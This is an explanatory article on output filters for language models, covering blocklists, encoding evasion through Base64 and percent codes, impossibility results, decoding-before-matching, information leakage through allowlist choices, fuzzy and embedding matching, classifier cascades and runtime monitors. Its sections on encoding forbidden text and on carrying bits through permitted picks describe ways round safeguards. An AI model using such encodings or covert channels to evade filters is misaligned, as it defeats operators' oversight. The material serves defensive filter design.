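"Banana" becomes "nsnnsnnnsnnn". No text in this code can contain "banana", because the code never uses a or b. The reader splits the text into pairs and looks up each pair. If the operator adds "nsnnsnnnsnnn" to the blocklist, swapping n and s in the second row gives another code that the list does not cover.

The same argument works for any finite blocklist that leaves infinitely many permitted texts. A writer can sort all possible texts by length and then alphabetically, sort the permitted texts the same way, and replace each text with the permitted text at the same position. Both sequences are infinite, so every text has a permitted replacement, and the reader can reverse the rule to recover the original. The argument fails only for a blocklist that forbids almost everything, such as every letter.

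Engineers design codes like this to reduce errors. Many storage and communication systems encode data in sequences that avoid certain patterns, such as long runs of zeros, according to *Encoding Semiconstrained Systems* (2016). *Constrained coding upper bounds via Goulden-Jackson cluster theorem* (2024) explains that some patterns are more likely than others to cause errors.

The field measures how much information a sequence can still carry by its capacity. If N(ℓ) is the number of permitted strings of length ℓ, *Error-Correcting Weakly Constrained Codes* (2026) defines the capacity as the limit of log₂ N(ℓ) / ℓ as ℓ grows. The toy alphabet without a ban has 4^ℓ strings of length ℓ, so its capacity is 2 bits per letter. With "banana" banned, the count follows the rule

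N(ℓ) = 4N(ℓ−1) − N(ℓ−6)

Any of four letters can follow a clean text, unless the new letter completes "banana". For long texts, the number of clean texts N grows by a factor of about 3.999 per letter, which gives a capacity of 1.9996 bits per letter. The ban therefore reduces the information a text can convey by less than 0.02%.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to any filter that judges a reply's meaning from the reply alone. If a text is forbidden because of what it conveys, any encoded version that the reader can decode should be forbidden too. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible rule turns one into the other. Without information about which rules the reader can use, a filter must therefore block everything or nothing.

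This conclusion assumes that the reader may hold any rule and that the model can apply any rule. Both assumptions are strong. The reader's rule could even turn "nab" into the wholesaler's full cargo list, but a reader with that rule already has the list. Glukhov and colleagues noted that models often made mistakes when applying such rules, though a model that can run programs may avoid them. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that the result depends on defining the rule by what the reader can decode and not as a fixed set of strings.

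### Web escapes and Base64

Most encoded text has nothing to do with secrecy. A web address cannot contain a space, so software writes the space as %20. Accented letters also have codes in web addresses and in HTML, the language of web pages.

| Format | "crème brûlée" |
|---|---|
| Web address | `cr%C3%A8me%20br%C3%BBl%C3%A9e` |
| HTML | `cr&#232;me br&#251;l&#233;e` |

A model that writes a link or a web page may routinely produce encoded text, which a browser will turn back into ordinary letters.

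Base64 is a format for sending any kind of data through systems that accept only plain characters. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, describes the standard version. It takes three bytes at a time, divides their 24 bits into four groups of six, and looks up each group in a table of 64 characters. For "ban", the steps are:

1. The bytes are 01100010, 01100001 and 01101110.
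2. The groups of six are 011000, 100110, 000101 and 101110, or 24, 38, 5 and 46.
3. The table gives Y, m, F and u.

In the same way, "ana" becomes "YW5h", so "banana" becomes "YmFuYW5h". Josefsson warns that Base64 hides a password from view but does not protect it, since anyone can reverse the encoding.

The same word is encoded differently depending on where it starts in a group of three bytes. The equals signs in the table pad an incomplete last group.

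| Text | Base64 | Part that does not depend on neighbouring text |
|---|---|---|
| banana | YmFuYW5h | YmFuYW5h |
| banana, after one space | IGJhbmFuYQ== | JhbmFuY |
| a banana | YSBiYW5hbmE= | iYW5hbm |

Only three starting places are possible, so a program can search for the three parts in the last column. YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns, does this. According to the code of YARA-X, a version in another programming language, one of the three must appear in the Base64 form of any text that contains the word. An operator can add all three to a blocklist as ordinary strings, which works for a mask as well as a filter.

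This shortcut is case-sensitive, because "Banana" becomes "QmFuYW5h". It also produces some false matches, because cutting off the ends discards part of the first and last letters. For example, the encoding of " ranana" also contains "JhbmFuY". YARA's documentation warns that one form of "This program cannot" also matches "Dhis program cannow", and advises against searching for single characters this way.

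### Decoding before matching

A filter can avoid the problem with capitals by decoding known formats before it searches. (Decoding here means reversing a format such as Base64, after the tokens have become text.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Search the text as it stands.
2. Find stretches that look encoded, and decode them.
3. Search the decoded text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to decode or the program reaches a set depth.

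Case folding has to wait until after decoding, because it would turn "YmFuYW5h" into "ymfuyw5h", which decodes to something else.

The decoding depth matters when one encoding contains another. If a link containing "ice%20cream" becomes part of a second link, the percent sign turns into %25 and the phrase becomes "ice%2520cream". The first round of decoding gives "ice%20cream" and the second gives "ice cream", so a filter with a depth of one would miss the phrase.

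Gitleaks, a tool that looks for passwords and access keys left in source code, follows a similar procedure. According to Gitleaks' *README.md* for version 8.26.0, it decodes three formats, with decoding switched off by default:

| Format | Shortest stretch it decodes |
|---|---|
| Percent codes, as in web addresses | No stated minimum |
| Hexadecimal (two characters for each byte) | 32 characters |
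| Base64 | 16 characters |

With these limits, Gitleaks would miss "YmFuYW5h", which has only eight characters. It also decodes only printable, unaccented text, so it would miss the Base64 form of "crème brûlée", although that form has 20 characters.

The limits are meant to reduce false matches. Many ordinary words are valid Base64, and *decoder_test.go*, a test file for a decoder, includes a chat message with many stretches that could be decoded but only one that should be. Four random characters have about a 5% chance of decoding to printable text, while 16 have about a 7 in a million chance. A higher minimum length therefore prevents most false decodings but misses short encoded words.

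According to Gitleaks, decoding adds very little to the scan time, partly because Gitleaks skips any stretch of text that has no digit and none of the characters +, /, - and _. According to a comment in its *base64.go*, this misses about 1% of Base64 text but avoids trying to decode many long names in program code.

Each format needs its own decoder. Another scanner, keyhog, has separate decoders for percent codes, HTML number codes, three kinds of escape code used in programming, and encoded words in email headers. Even a supported format can have variants. Email software breaks Base64 into lines of up to 76 characters, and email decoders ignore the line breaks. The network scanner described in *base64-keywords.rst* follows Josefsson's stricter default and discards everything from the first invalid character onwards, so it would miss a word on the second line.

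A filter can also try every version of a simple code. The letter shift that turned "banana" into "cbobob" has only 25 versions in English. But if each letter may stand for any other, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ versions, too many to try one by one. Decoding before matching covers only the formats and depths that the operator has chosen.

### What one choice from an allowlist can convey

An allowlist does not have this problem. The trie permits "YmFuYW5h" only if someone put it on the list, and the same is true of any paraphrase, translation or code. Glukhov and colleagues describe a set of approved outputs as a way to ensure that no unexpected text reaches the user, though it makes the model less useful.

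The choice among listed strings can still carry information. If the model and the reader share a meaning for each string, choosing one of K strings conveys up to log₂ K bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| List | Entries | Most bits per pick |
|---|---|---|
| "ban", "banana" and "nab" | 3 | 1.6 |
| A list of 1,024 strings | 1,024 | 10 |
| American diagnosis codes | 74,719 | 16.2 |
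| YouTube's recent videos | 20 million | 24.3 |

A pick conveys this much only if all entries are equally likely. In the earlier example, where a mask produces "ax" 90% of the time and "by" 10%, one pick conveys 0.47 bits on average, not a full bit.

The information in successive picks adds up. Spelling "banana" in the toy alphabet takes 12 bits, so two picks from a list of 1,024, at 10 bits each, are enough. Glukhov and colleagues point out that even two permitted replies could convey any text over enough requests, and that only a list with a single entry prevents this. By comparison, one reply of 1,000 letters under the ban on "banana" can carry almost 2,000 bits.

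An operator can limit the total by capping the number of requests. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend access controls, which restrict the data and tools available to a model. If the wholesaler's model has no access to the shipping records, it cannot reveal their contents in any wording.

The limit also holds only if the trie covers the whole reply. Many systems ask for a label from a fixed list and a short explanation. The trie restricts the label, but the explanation can contain a forbidden string, a paraphrase or encoded text. Fields that look more restricted can also carry a lot of information. A six-digit number can carry up to 20 bits, and the order of ten different list entries can carry almost 22.

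### Approximate matching

An operator who needs free text but cares about its meaning has to use a different kind of check, usually one that scores each text and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer forbidden texts through but blocks more permitted ones.

Approximate matching is the closest to an ordinary blocklist. It measures how similar a piece of the reply is in spelling to a listed string. One common measure, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one string into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score, which is multiplied by 100 here to give a scale of 0 to 100.

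| Compared with "banana" | Changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| bananna (a misspelling) | 1 | 86 |
| bandana | 1 | 86 |
| Bananen (German plural, after case folding) | 2 | 71 |
| cabana | 2 | 67 |
| cbobob | 6 | 0 |

A threshold of 80 catches the misspelling but also blocks "bandana". Lowering it to 70 also catches the German plural, and lowering it to 65 also blocks "cabana". No useful threshold catches the coded form or "the long yellow fruit", because the method compares letters, not meanings.

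Banks use approximate matching to check customers against lists of people and companies under sanctions. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested several methods on 2,756 pairs of company names and street addresses. "Havin Bank Limited", for example, should match "Havin Bank Ltd" but not "Haven Banking Co." As the threshold for a match rose from 80 to 95, the letter-based methods returned a larger share of correct matches, but they found far fewer of the true matches.

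Allen and Hatfield also asked language models to score the pairs. Compared with the best letter-based method, the larger models gave 92% fewer false alarms and found 11% more true matches on average. Results on real names may differ, because the test covered only ten countries and the Latin alphabet, and another language model helped write the close variants.

The language models were more accurate but much slower. The larger models took about 180 seconds for 400 comparisons, while the letter-based methods took 7 milliseconds. At those rates, comparing each word of a 500-word reply with 1,000 blocklist entries, one at a time, would take about 9 seconds with letter-based matching and 62 hours with one of the larger models.

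To reduce the delay, Allen and Hatfield tried a cascade that accepted exact matches and pairs scoring above 98, rejected pairs scoring below 45, and sent only the rest to a language model. This cut the time by 45% with almost the same accuracy. They chose both limits after seeing the results of their own test, so another set of names may need different ones.

### Embedding similarity

A program can compare meanings more directly with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings embeddings that are close together. The entity retrieval systems that preceded GENRE worked similarly.

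The operator writes examples of what the model must not convey, such as "The ship carries bananas", and stores their embeddings. The program computes an embedding for each sentence of the reply and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies two embeddings number by number, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of their vector lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the stored example has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a sentence in the reply has (0.6, 0.8), both lengths are 1 and the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would block the reply.

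This method can catch "The long yellow fruit gets in on Tuesday", which shares almost no words with the example. It makes errors because sharing a subject is different from conveying a fact. "The ship carries no bananas" and a harmless question about banana prices may score high, while a reply that reveals the cargo only when combined with an earlier sentence may score low. Encoded text often gets an embedding unrelated to its meaning, because the network has to recognise the code first.

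### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to distinguish permitted text from forbidden text using examples labelled by people or other models. It takes the reply, often with the user's request, and returns a probability or a verdict with a confidence score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that also names the rule a text appears to break. An application can block high-confidence cases and send others to a larger classifier or a person.

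The AI company Anthropic uses one classifier for requests to its model Claude and another for the replies. *Exstill* (2026) summarises a 2025 test by Sharma and colleagues with 10,000 artificial attempts to obtain forbidden content. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. With the classifiers, the share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation rose by 23.7%.

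Even a small rise in refusals matters when forbidden requests are rare. If 100 out of a million requests sought forbidden content and the same rates applied, about 4 of the 100 would succeed, while the classifiers would refuse about 3,800 more ordinary requests. The 4.4% is a result for both classifiers together, so it does not measure how many forbidden replies the output classifier alone would miss.

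False alarms are much more common when a permitted text resembles a forbidden one. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures two text classifiers by the share of harmful requests they block minus the share of harmless requests they block. The differences were 87 and 80 percentage points with ordinary harmless requests, but fell to 22 and 71 with harmless requests chosen to be difficult.

These differences also put limits on the error rates. Since no classifier can block more than 100% or less than 0% of any group, the rates must lie in these ranges:

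| Error | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | At most 13% | At most 20% |
| False alarms, ordinary requests | At most 13% | At most 20% |
| False alarms, difficult requests | 65% to 78% | 9% to 29% |

The first classifier therefore looks slightly better on ordinary requests but far worse on difficult ones. A false alarm rate is hard to interpret without a description of the harmless texts tested.

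An operator can choose a threshold that caps the false alarm rate. Suppose the classifier scores 999 permitted texts, and the operator blocks a new text only if it scores above the tenth highest of these. If the new text is also permitted and comes from the same mix of texts, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten and being wrongly blocked.

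*ConformalGuard* (2026) applies this idea to classifiers for unwanted and fraudulent email. The guarantee covers false alarms, not the share of forbidden messages the classifier catches. If forbidden texts receive the same range of scores as permitted ones, the filter in the example will catch 1% of them. The guarantee also fails if the mix of permitted texts changes.

Large services use cascades here too. *Exstill* describes a system at OpenAI in which a fast classifier flags replies on sensitive biological subjects, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see them. The slower model checks only flagged replies, so it cannot catch any that the classifier misses. If each catches 95% of the forbidden replies it receives, the cascade catches about 90%.

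### Why undecidability leaves room for useful checks

Amer and colleagues show that if a model can write any finite text, then for some rules about meaning, no software filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. One example is a rule about what a program in the output will do, because that question is undecidable in general for arbitrary programs. The result does not establish how often a filter must be wrong.

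A filter's average error can be as small as an operator likes. For any fixed mix of outputs, some finite set of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of what the model writes. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in that set blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of replies. Amer and colleagues prove that such a filter exists for every rule, but no single method can construct it in all cases.

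Limiting the length of replies also removes the theoretical obstacle, because the set of possible outputs is then finite and a table could list the right verdict for each, though that table may be far too large to build. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that some specially constructed models produce harmful outputs that no fast filter can reject. The result does not establish how well filters can work on the models in use.

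Some rules become decidable if the system checks something other than the text. No program can determine from the code alone whether an arbitrary program will ever delete a file. But a monitor that checks every command as the program runs can stop each deletion before it happens, without stopping any program that never attempts one. Amer and colleagues prove that this method is exact as long as the monitor observes and can stop every action.

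When a filter can only imperfectly enforce a rule about meaning, they recommend stating the tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to, and the kind of adversary it assumes. A filter with a low average error rate can still fail often against someone who searches for its misses, so an operator has to measure the average rate and the rate under attack separately.
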